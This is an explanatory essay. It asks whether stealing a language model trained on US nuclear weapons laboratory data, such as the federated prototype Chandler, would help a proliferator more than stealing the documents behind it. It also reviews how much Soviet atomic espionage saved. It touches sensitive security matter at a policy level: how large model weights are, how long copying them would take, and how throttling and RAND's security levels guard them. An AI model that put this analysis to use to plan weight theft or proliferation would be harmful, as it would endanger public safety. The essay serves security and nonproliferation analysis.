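# Would a Stolen Nuclear-Trained Language Model Help a Proliferator More Than Stolen Documents?

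## What a thief could take and how its value is measured

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to states and groups that do not have them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Making one requires fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) and knowledge that governments have tried to keep secret since the 1940s. Some of that knowledge has leaked through spies, sales and gifts between governments, mostly in papers and drawings or through people who knew it.

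The US nuclear weapons laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have trained a shared language model on their own data. Their parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is building the computing capacity to extend this work. In June 2026, the agency announced the first cloud system with enterprise authorization to process secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026). The system will also support the agency's part in the Genesis Mission, a federal program that began in November 2025 to speed up science with AI.

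A thief could copy a laboratory's archive of nuclear weapons documents, or only the language model that the laboratory trained on them. The question is which theft would bring a state or group closer to a working weapon, and by how much.

### Papers, weights and skill

Either the model or the documents would fit on a portable drive. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, puts one copy of a model with 70 billion parameters at about 130 gigabytes, and the first set of laboratory text that Sandia added to it at about 150 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At about four characters per token, that text takes up about 600 megabytes, so the model is roughly two hundred times as large. Carlson does not say how much of the text is secret. The model's larger size does not mean it contains more secrets, because most of what such a model holds comes from the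 public text its original developer trained it on.

The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes them as the parameters that represent the model's learning. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where its owner can't monitor or limit its use.

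The laboratories started with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, and trained them further on text they chose. This further training is fine-tuning in the broad sense, and it changes the weights. A nuclear-trained model is a language model whose weights have changed through training on nuclear weapons data.

A retrieval system instead looks up passages in a store of documents while it answers, and its weights don't change. If the system were built on an open-weight model, a thief who copied only the weights would get a model that was already free to download. Retrieval would also have been simpler for the three laboratories, but it requires every user's system to have access to the documents, and the laboratories cannot easily pass their data to one another. They want, in Carlson's words, to "share the model without sharing the data".

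That aim depends on how far a model can learn what is useful in a text without retaining the text itself. Models sometimes memorize passages of their training text and can reproduce them. According to Sandia Lab News, the researchers are still working to ensure that their model will understand the shared data without memorizing or replicating it. A thief would get a model that can reason about the subject, and would also get parts of the archive if the researchers fail to prevent memorization.

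US law calls the information at stake Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private individual working from public sources.

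In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had compiled from interviews and public material. It argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson conclude that a language model's answer could be Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from the open literature, and that the weights themselves might count as born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from them.

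Documents and model weights both start from explicit knowledge, which people can set down in words, drawings, equations or code. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but builders elsewhere often failed until they brought in someone who had worked on one. The physicist Merle Tuve hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

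The line between the two kinds of knowledge moves over time. Dennis notes that copying DNA in the laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and now takes buying a machine and learning to operate it. One of the main disputes about a language model's value to a thief is whether it can absorb skill in a similar way. One reason to doubt this is that a model learns from what people wrote down. But an archive may hold records of failures and corrections along with finished designs, and those records would contain some of what a newcomer otherwise learns by trial and error.

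### The program and the four thieves

A weapons program begins with a political decision and an organization able to carry it out. Dennis's partial list of what a state needs besides the will includes physicists, chemists, materials and electronics specialists, computing power, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage large-scale construction. Even the wartime United States moved slowly at this stage. Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research, went through three scientific committees before asking President Roosevelt to approve a full effort to find out whether a bomb was possible.

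The program must then obtain fissile material, usually by enriching uranium or by making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the spent fuel. Weaponization turns that material into a working, deliverable weapon. A nuclear test shows whether the design works, though a state may choose not to conduct one. Delivery requires an aircraft, a missile or another way to reach a target. In *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today?*, Albright (2024) compares fissile material, weaponization and delivery to the poles of a tent, because a state needs all three and the one that takes longest determines when the weapon is ready.

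The main obstacle to building a weapon depends on the thief. A non-state group, such as a terrorist organization, would have to steal or buy nuclear material, and Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, treat access to that material as the main bottleneck. They also allow that such a group might be able to build a crude device from public information. If they are right on both counts, secret knowledge would help the group little, whether it came from documents or a model, because the group lacks material more than knowledge.

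A state starting from little has territory, revenue and time, but few specialists and no material. It has the most to learn from what it steals but may be the least able to use it. Libya tried to buy a complete system for making weapons from the Pakistani supplier A. Q. Khan, and Dennis finds it entirely unclear who in the country could have used it.

The position is different for a state that already has fissile material or a large civil nuclear program. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know the complete fuel cycle, the industrial chain that produces and reprocesses nuclear fuel, but have not built weapons. Such a state can "hedge" by building up its abilities under a lawful civil program while putting off the decision about a bomb. Weapons secrets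 bear directly on weaponization, the step it has not taken.

An existing nuclear power wants weapons that are lighter, more reliable or of a new type, rather than a first weapon sooner, and it employs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) draws on expert opinion collected over a year for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The experts interviewed expected states with strong technical expertise and resources to gain most from AI, especially where they could use proprietary or classified data. This is informed judgment, and Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that there are few historical cases and solid datasets.

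### Value as a difference

The proliferation value of a stolen item is the time, money, failure or risk of detection it spares a weapons program, compared with the program's baseline. The baseline is what the program could do without the theft, using the open literature, its own experts and whatever AI models it can get. Even a genuine, closely guarded secret has no value to a program whose own physicists worked it out years ago.

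The baseline for weapon design was high long before language models existed. The National Security Archive (2025) published records of a 1960s experiment in which a few young physicists at Livermore produced a credible weapon design from open sources in three years. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024) applied the same standard to AI, asking whether a language model has a distinct new role or only repackages what a person could find online, and whether it can pass on tacit knowledge.

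A nuclear-trained model is more likely than a public one to offer a proliferator something distinct. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model trained without access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. Bajema and Zarka likewise count good data among the things most proliferators cannot get. Someone who stole a nuclear-trained model would gain the effects of training on such data. But the *Progressive* case shows that a person who combines public facts well enough can arrive at a secret without having seen it, and a capable public model might do the same.

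The baseline also rises as public models improve. Allison and Herzog point out that developers have commercial reasons to make general models better at mathematics, coding and science, which also makes the models more competent at weapons-relevant work. In their simulations of the contest between concealment and detection, the capability of technologies that help a proliferator doubles every 36, 25 or 7 months, depending on the scenario. These rates are assumptions for exploring possible futures, not measurements from weapons programs, but at any of them a stolen model with fixed abilities would lose its lead over public tools.

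Carlson lists models from Meta's Llama 3 family, whose training data end in December 2023, as the project's original base. Anyone can download those models, and newer ones, so only the change made by the nuclear training counts towards the value of the theft. An older stolen model may also reason poorly compared with a much better public one. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in an NNSA program office, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to "train, and consistently retrain" models with its classified datasets, so a later theft could yield a stronger model.

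The contents of stolen documents stay the same, but they can become easier to use as public AI models get better at searching and explaining them. Progress in public AI can therefore make an archive more valuable even as it reduces a stolen model's general advantage. A fair comparison must assume that the document thief can also use the AI models available at the time of the theft.

Researchers who test AI systems usually measure uplift, which is the gain in people's performance when they have a given tool. Bajema and Zarka apply the word to novices and use "raising the ceiling" for cases where AI extends what skilled people can do. Uplift is evidence about proliferation value, but it is a narrower measure. Someone who answers technical questions better with a model's help has gained uplift, but the program saves time only if the lack of those answers was delaying it.

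### Time to a weapon

Time is the easiest part of proliferation value to set out in numbers. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, treated a weapons program as an industrial project, a network of tasks in which some must wait for others, and estimated the earliest date at which it could finish. A much simplified version of the idea has only three terms:

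**Time to a weapon = the longer of (material time, weaponization time) + final assembly time**

Material time runs until the program has enough fissile material for one weapon. Weaponization time covers the work that can be done before the material arrives, such as choosing a design and building and testing the non-nuclear parts. Final assembly time covers the work that requires both the material and the other parts. The first two periods run in parallel, and assembly cannot begin until the longer one ends.

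The table shows the effect of a theft that shortens weaponization by 12 months. The figures are in months and are invented for illustration.

| Program | Material | Weaponization | Final assembly | Total before theft | Total after theft | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from little | 60 | 24 | 3 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Large civil program | 18 | 24 | 3 | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Material nearly in hand | 1 | 24 | 3 | 27 | 15 | 12 |

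The same theft saves nothing in one program and a full year in another. In the middle row, half the gain disappears because material becomes the longer branch once weaponization drops below 18 months. In general, a theft that shortens weaponization by *s* months saves either *s* months or the amount by which weaponization exceeded material time, whichever is less. It saves no time if material was already the longer branch. The same rule applies to stolen knowledge about producing material, which helps only where material is the longer branch. Stealing the material itself can remove most of that branch, and Harney and colleagues made a separate estimate for a program that acquires stolen highly enriched uranium metal.

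This assumes that the two branches run in parallel. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that US intelligence made the same assumption in its estimate for Iran at the time of the 2015 nuclear agreement. A small program might have to use the same few experts for both branches, one after the other, in which case a month saved on either would be a month saved overall. Knowledge that speeds up the shorter branch could also free people and money for the longer one, which could help the program finish sooner.

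The formula leaves out cost and reliability. Dennis expects a program without tacit knowledge to fail more often early on, spend more on trial and error, and take longer; he calls the lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A stolen item might spare a program several expensive failures on the shorter branch without helping it finish any sooner.

This measure also leaves out secrecy, which time saved on the shorter branch can help a good deal. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, whereas weaponization can take place in small laboratories that are hard to observe. Albright describes how a state that can enrich quickly could work on the weapon first and divert its uranium only near the end. Inspectors are likely to notice the diversion, so other governments would have much less warning, even though the finishing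 date would be the same.

The formula also leaves out sophistication. It counts only the time saved in reaching a first device, and a crude device may come well before a warhead that fits on a missile. For an existing nuclear power, the time saved is zero by definition, no matter how much a theft might improve its arsenal.

Three advantages of a stolen model over stolen documents recur in the debate. A model can combine facts scattered across thousands of documents. Case Lackner and Kara consulted experts about attacks on nuclear facilities, and those experts generally saw this ability as the primary risk from advanced AI. Unlike a document, a model can also answer follow-up questions when work goes wrong. Finally, it might supply some of the tacit knowledge a program lacks, since Allison and Herzog think models may come to guide less experienced staff through weaponization. Sceptics, most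 directly Bajema and Zarka, reply that AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium or replace hands-on experience in assembling and maintaining complex nuclear systems.

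## Chandler: a language model trained across three US weapons laboratories

Chandler is a prototype language model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built together over about a year and reported in December 2025. Of the models the laboratories have described publicly, it is the closest to a nuclear-trained one, although they have not said that they trained it on classified text.

The laboratories wanted their own model because commercial ones did not serve them well. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models "often fall short in their response to NNSA mission-relevant queries" because their developers have no access to the laboratories' specialized data. Sandia National Laboratories' project page, *ASC Federated Models*, describes a larger aim of tailoring models to "ND applications" (ND stands for nuclear deterrence), which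 might shorten a modernization cycle of more than ten years.

### How three archives shape one set of weights

The laboratories used federated learning, a way to train one model on data that stay in several places. Each laboratory started with the same open-weight model, trained its copy on its own text, and shared the changed weights but not the text. Software averaged the three sets of weights into a single model, which every laboratory used to start the next round.

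Suppose that one of the model's billions of weights ends a round at 0.40 at Sandia, 0.46 at Los Alamos and 0.49 at Livermore. If the laboratories count equally, the averaged model gets 0.45. The usual version of the method gives more influence to a participant with more text:

**New weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)**

Here *w* is the weight at each laboratory after a round of training and *n* is the amount of text that laboratory used. Carlson notes that the three laboratories' text is not evenly balanced, so under this rule the largest archive would shape the model most.

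The team also needed to compare a federated model with one trained on everything in one place. Doing this with the laboratories' own data would have meant pooling them, so the team used about 2 billion tokens of public papers posted to the preprint server arXiv since January 2024, just after the base models' training data end. It split the papers three ways and trained models on the whole collection, on Sandia's share alone, and by federation. With 8 billion parameters, these runs took 45, 15 and 28 hours respectively. With 70 billion, the first two took 38 and 12 hours, and the federated run was still unfinished when Carlson presented the work in August 2026. Carlson reports no test scores, so it is hard to say how much a model loses through averaging.

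The unfinished run also affects what a thief could take today. The 70-billion-parameter model is the project's largest, and the team had completed federated versions on the public test data only at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models that small are generally weaker at reasoning than the best public ones. The team has since added a 30-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker Nvidia to its list of base models.

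### Using secrets and training on them

Sandia Lab News does not describe the prototype's data as classified. Carlson calls the data "proprietary", which can include much sensitive but unclassified material. The clearest reference to classified data comes from Si Hammond, the NNSA official quoted earlier on retraining, and concerns future work. He said the agency "is going to need an enduring capability" to train models on its classified datasets, and called federated training a critical tool for building it. Chandler shows that the three laboratories can train a joint model without pooling their data, but it is not publicly known whether they have since done so with Restricted Data.

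A model can also work with secrets it never trained on. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories can use the model, and the planned work on Venado includes studying how plutonium ages. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed security, delivered the model's weights in locked metal briefcases in May 2025.

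OpenAI finished training those weights before they reached Los Alamos, and they do not change when the model reads a secret report. A thief who copied them from Venado would have a valuable commercial product but no laboratory secrets. The secrets would be in the documents and conversations stored on the same computer, which are a separate target. Vox writes that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are "now training data" for AI, but does not link this to OpenAI's model. No public account shows that Los Alamos trained o3 on its data.

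The Genesis Mission is ambiguous in the same way. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, wrote in September 2026 that Genesis would use the government's classified datasets, and that the agency would use the platform to improve warhead designs and discover new materials. "Using" a dataset could mean training a model on it or only letting a model read it. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes one example at length, Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The laboratories designed it with a commercial model licensed for government use. Williams explains that when such a model runs on classified computers with no outside connection, only the US government sees what it produces.

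Even so, the infrastructure for training on secrets is growing. In June 2026, NNSA announced a classified cloud, set up with Amazon Web Services, that will connect its laboratories, production plants and other sites. It supports engineering, simulation and data analysis. NNSA did not mention training a language model there, but a shared environment authorized to process Restricted Data would remove one of the practical obstacles to training one.

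Carlson's team is also adapting its federated system to train "Foundation PDE models" for Genesis. These models learn to approximate the results of physical simulations based on partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how heat, pressure and other physical quantities change across space and time. A stolen model of this kind would be closer to a fast, approximate simulation program than to a library that answers questions.

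The Pentagon has considered a similar step with its own classified data. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reported that defense officials were discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department would first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The classified data includes surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which would be of little use to someone building a nuclear weapon.

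By September 2026, the Pentagon was running several companies' models on classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other suppliers. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, has announced that eight companies will deploy their technology on its classified networks. These arrangements are for using models, and there is no public confirmation that training on classified data has begun.

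### What a thief would hold

If the laboratories trained a successor to Chandler on Restricted Data and someone copied its weights, the main advantage over stolen documents would be breadth. People who do classified work are supposed to see only what their jobs require, whatever their clearance. An insider can usually steal only the documents that the job, or a lapse in security, makes accessible. Federated training, by contrast, produces averaged weights that carry some effect of all three laboratories' archives. Sandia Lab News says only that the laboratories' datasets are "not easily shareable", so some people may be allowed to read all three, but there can't be many.

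Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a similar concern about the Pentagon plan. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department used one model, staff could get information they are not cleared to see. Mehta was talking about authorized users, but combining information in one model would also help a thief. Each laboratory receives the averaged model at the end of a round, so a thief who could reach the weights at any one of them would get what the model had learned at all three. The value of the theft would depend on how much of the training text the weights retain.

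File size affects how easily a thief could copy the model or the documents. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 billion bytes. That matches Carlson's figure of 130 gigabytes if a gigabyte is 2^30 bytes, though Carlson's slide lists a four-byte format, which would double the size. Sandia's initial 150 million tokens come to roughly 110 million words, or 225,000 pages at 500 words a page. Those pages would weigh about a tonne if printed single-sided.

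The table shows file sizes and how long each file would take to transfer, first at an ordinary office network speed and then on a line the owner has deliberately slowed. Scanned pages are counted at 100 kilobytes each, and the speeds are illustrative.

| Stolen item | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia's initial text set, as plain text | 0.6 GB | 48 seconds | 80 minutes |
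| The same text as scanned pages | 22 GB | 30 minutes | 2 days |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 3 hours | 13 days |
| One-terabyte model | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 3 months |

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) discusses how to protect advanced models from foreign governments. Weight files can run to terabytes, but the article points out that copying them is trivial for anyone whose access is not "throttled", or deliberately slowed. A slow connection gives the owner days or weeks to notice that a large model is being copied, while a plain-text archive could be copied within a morning. The difference shrinks if the thief is an insider with a portable drive. Classified computers have no connection to the internet, so stealing from one would probably require an insider, or at least physical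 access.

A thief would need a computer that can run the model. A 70-billion-parameter model fits in the memory of two Nvidia H100 processors, the type that Sandia and Los Alamos use for training, and an 8-billion-parameter model can run on a good desktop computer. This hardware is a minor expense for a state and a manageable one for many smaller groups. Planners should assume that any refusals the developers built into the model would not protect it after a theft. A government model may also have few refusals to begin with. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

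Documents need a patient and knowledgeable reader but no special hardware, and they show where their information comes from. A laboratory report has a title, a date, an author and often a revision number, so a reader can tell that one design replaced another or that a later test contradicted an earlier result. Training does not reliably preserve those links. A model may blend an abandoned idea with its replacement, and its user may not be able to tell whether an answer comes from the secret archive, comes from the public text in the base model, or is made up. An experienced weapons program could check such answers, but a beginner, who would gain most from being able to ask questions, would have the most trouble spotting the wrong ones.

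Stolen documents could also include material that Chandler cannot currently learn from. Carlson describes the models as text-only "for now" and lists equations and figures among the team's difficulties in preparing the public papers. Much of an engineering archive consists of drawings, measurements and computer files. At Los Alamos, Vox's reporter saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network. A text-only model trained on written reports might have learned the conclusions drawn from such data, but someone who stole the model would not have the data itself.

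The thief would also lack the rest of the laboratory. NNSA (2026) reports that Aires Tide was fifteen times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than a vehicle made by traditional methods. But the agency combined AI with two of its largest supercomputers, 3D printing and a production site in Kansas City, then dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two flight tests. Those savings are weak evidence of how much the AI would help someone who had only the weights.

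Both the stolen model and the stolen documents are fixed at a date, but the document thief, unlike the model thief, can use the papers to train a newer model. Carlson's figures give a rough idea of the training time. The team trained its 70-billion-parameter model at a single site in 38 hours, using 64 processors and going through 2 billion tokens of text twice. Sandia's 150 million tokens are about a thirteenth as many, so the same equipment could process them in around three hours.

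That is only the computing time. Cleaning the text would take longer, and Carlson found that more compute-intensive training methods gave better results. Still, a state with the documents could start from a newer open-weight model than the laboratories had used, or skip the training and use retrieval. Either way, it could check the answers against the originals. Reconstructing the documents from a model is much harder, because nobody can count on recovering a complete archive from its weights.

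Documents are therefore more useful to steal than a model trained on the same text, at least for a thief with some technical staff. The model is most likely to be worth more if it covers an archive the thief could never have copied. A thief choosing between one department's papers and a model trained on three laboratories' records would have to decide whether the model's wider coverage makes up for its information being partial and uncertain, since the papers are complete and can be checked.

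### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a system that holds model weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and proposes five levels of security against theft. The fifth is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. One of the report's main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems.

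Federated training works against that advice because the averaging step needs several copies of the model at once, and weights travel between the laboratories in every round. Carlson's team tried both "swarm learning", in which the laboratories exchange weights directly and a randomly chosen one averages them, and an arrangement in which a central server does the averaging. The team uses the server for its larger models, mainly to save memory, and this also leaves fewer places where all three sets of weights come together. The laboratories have signed an agreement on how they transfer weights and manage data.

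On the other hand, a weapons laboratory starts with far better physical security than a typical AI company. Nevo told AI Frontiers that purpose-built data centers for advanced AI could copy the design of the sealed facilities where US defense agencies handle their most sensitive information, with thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks. The weapons laboratories already work under similar rules. Commercial developers have further to go. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that hopes to give US AI companies the option of RAND's fifth security level within three years.

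Walls and guards offer less protection against people who are allowed inside. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model, an ancestor of Chandler's base models, to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta could not recover the copies. The laboratories vet and watch their staff much more closely than Meta did its outside researchers, so the case is little evidence of how likely a leak from them would be. But a copy of their weights would be just as hard to recover.

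No theft of Chandler, or of any other model trained on nuclear weapons data, is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because the laboratories first reported the prototype in December 2025, copying leaves the original in place, and a government that discovered such a theft might well keep it secret. The publicly known thefts of weapon knowledge involved papers, computer files and people.

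## The Soviet bomb: what stolen documents saved

The best known of those thefts helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, followed the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier. Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of that design in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. This is about as strong a case for the value of stolen documents as history offers, because the documents were good, the physicists who received them were first-rate, and after Hiroshima their government gave them whatever they asked for.

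### What the spies passed on

The first important document came from Britain. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* describes how John Cairncross, secretary to the chairman of a government scientific committee, leaked a secret report in the fall of 1941. The report, by a group of physicists called the MAUD committee, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944 and worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb. He gave Moscow sketches and a description of the weapon, and kept passing information from Britain's nuclear research center until 1948. Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, delivered an update on the plutonium bomb in December 1944. David Greenglass, a machinist there, supplied notes and drawings. None of the three knew the others were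 spying.

The list may still be incomplete. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, but they were still waiting for the US government to release files that would show what his work had been, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Any estimate of what espionage saved is therefore based on a partial record of what the spies delivered.

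The known haul of stolen documents was large for its time. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, mentioned about 3,000 pages of new material in a letter to the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria. A physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Both figures come from *Notes on Dark Sun*, which quotes at length from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. At 500 words a page, the 10,000 pages would fill a text file of less than 30 megabytes, under a twentieth of the text that Sandia first added to Chandler.

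### From the safe to the laboratory

Very few people in Moscow were allowed to read the papers. In a talk to the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin explained that Beria and Kurchatov strictly controlled access. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see the papers, and they had to sign a promise not to share what they read.

Kurchatov therefore had to use the secrets without revealing that he had them. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of David Holloway's history of the same name, describes how Kurchatov proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars. Many colleagues assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Others admired his intuition, as Holloway recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

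The papers helped Kurchatov choose among approaches. He wrote to a senior official that they made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". After the war, he and Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, were under pressure to finish quickly. They decided to copy the American plutonium weapon because they had information about it.

The Soviets also avoided at least one serious dead end. Fuchs and Hall both reported that the simpler of the two American bomb types would not work with plutonium, which needed a different method called implosion. Dennis notes that Los Alamos had originally planned to use the simpler type for both uranium and plutonium. According to Holloway, the property of plutonium that ruled this out was entirely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. Without the warning, they might have discovered it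 only after their own reactors had made plutonium.

Kurchatov also used the papers to check results. Rhodes quotes a story Soviet physicists told about theorists bringing him a new formula. He would open his safe, compare the formula with the American papers, and tell them, "No, it is not right." This saved the theorists from building on a mistake, but they still had to redo the calculation. The papers gave the project direction and a way to check its answers, but most of the staff did the work as if the papers did not exist.

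Much of what the Soviet project needed was public. On August 12, 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project. Its censors aimed to release only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that public sources, including the report, showed how many plants a program had to build and the order of the main processes. The Soviets translated the report and distributed it far more widely than the stolen papers. Because the report was available without theft, the value of the stolen documents lies in what it left out. Dennis points out that it contained little about the plutonium bomb, the subject on which Fuchs and Hall had the most to offer.

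### Estimates of the time saved

The most familiar estimate of the time saved is one to two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave it in a magazine interview in November 1950, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This suggests the loss was serious, but it doesn't show how many years the Soviets saved, and the newspaper reported no calculation behind the figure.

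Dean also knew little about the Soviet side. Gordin notes that the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly. In June 1951 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Parliament that his government could only imagine what the Soviets knew about atomic weapons, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951). The US Congress's atomic energy committee was less cautious. Time's *Worse Than Murder* quotes its conclusion that Fuchs had "accomplished greater damage than any other spy" in the history of nations, but this cannot be converted into an estimate of how many months he saved the Soviets.

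Holloway had much better evidence, including Soviet archives and interviews with people who built the bomb. Carnegie Quarterly reports his view that stolen secrets cut months or even years from the program. It adds that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. That is 16 to 40 months after the actual test, a range that overlaps Dean's but extends well beyond it.

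Predictions from the time offer a rough check. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of when the Soviets would build their first bomb, none of which explicitly allowed for espionage. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz suggested five. Both forecasts point to 1951, two years after the actual date, which would mean espionage saved two years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, settled on about 20 years, which would mean it saved about 16. The forecasts mostly reflect what each person thought was difficult about building a bomb.

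Haynes puts the gain higher, arguing in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies* that the Soviets needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower the Americans had spent, because they learned what did not work. The dates do not support the claim about time, since the Soviet crash program took four years from August 1945 and Gordin puts the American effort at three and a half. Haynes may well be right that espionage saved the Soviets time and money, but judging that requires a comparison with a Soviet program without spies, which would still have had the Smyth Report and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

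Gordin thinks the gain was smaller, calling espionage important but "not as important as people tend to think". He gives no figure, and in his response to reviewers in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), he explains that he avoids speculating about how events might have gone differently. One to two years is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true gain could well be smaller or larger.

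### Uranium and the building of an industry

The main reason for a low estimate of what the documents saved is that the Soviet Union lacked uranium. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough for the project. Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. The Soviets did not find large deposits in their occupation zone in Germany until 1946.

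Official figures for 1951 show how much of the effort went into this problem. Of the more than 600,000 people Holloway counts in the project, about 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and over 100,000 more prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Construction employed another 200,000. The weapons laboratory and all the production plants together employed about 100,000.

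One seizure of uranium may have helped the Soviet project as much as many of the stolen papers did. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it to the Soviet Union. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started in December 1946. That equals the low end of Dean's estimate of the time saved by everything Fuchs passed on, though a year saved on the reactor need not mean a year saved on the bomb.

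The program also ran late despite the stolen papers. Kurchatov's first target for a bomb was 1947. The reactor that made the plutonium started only in June 1948, according to the physicist Rudolf Peierls's review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Holloway recalled in his interview that problems then closed the reactor for a year. The stoppage was probably shorter, since the test came only 14 months after the reactor started, but it was clearly a serious setback.

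Uranium enrichment went worse. The stolen papers described American enrichment installations, and the Soviets pursued enrichment alongside plutonium, but they still needed years to make the process work and had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway believes they would have used it in a bomb of the simpler type if they had had it sooner.

Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage, damaged heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the project most. Stalin could reduce those delays by force. He used prisoners as labor, took factories from Central and Eastern Europe, and ignored his own population's hardship. Gordin thinks the physics was the one part that terror could not speed up, and it was also the part that stolen documents could help with most directly.

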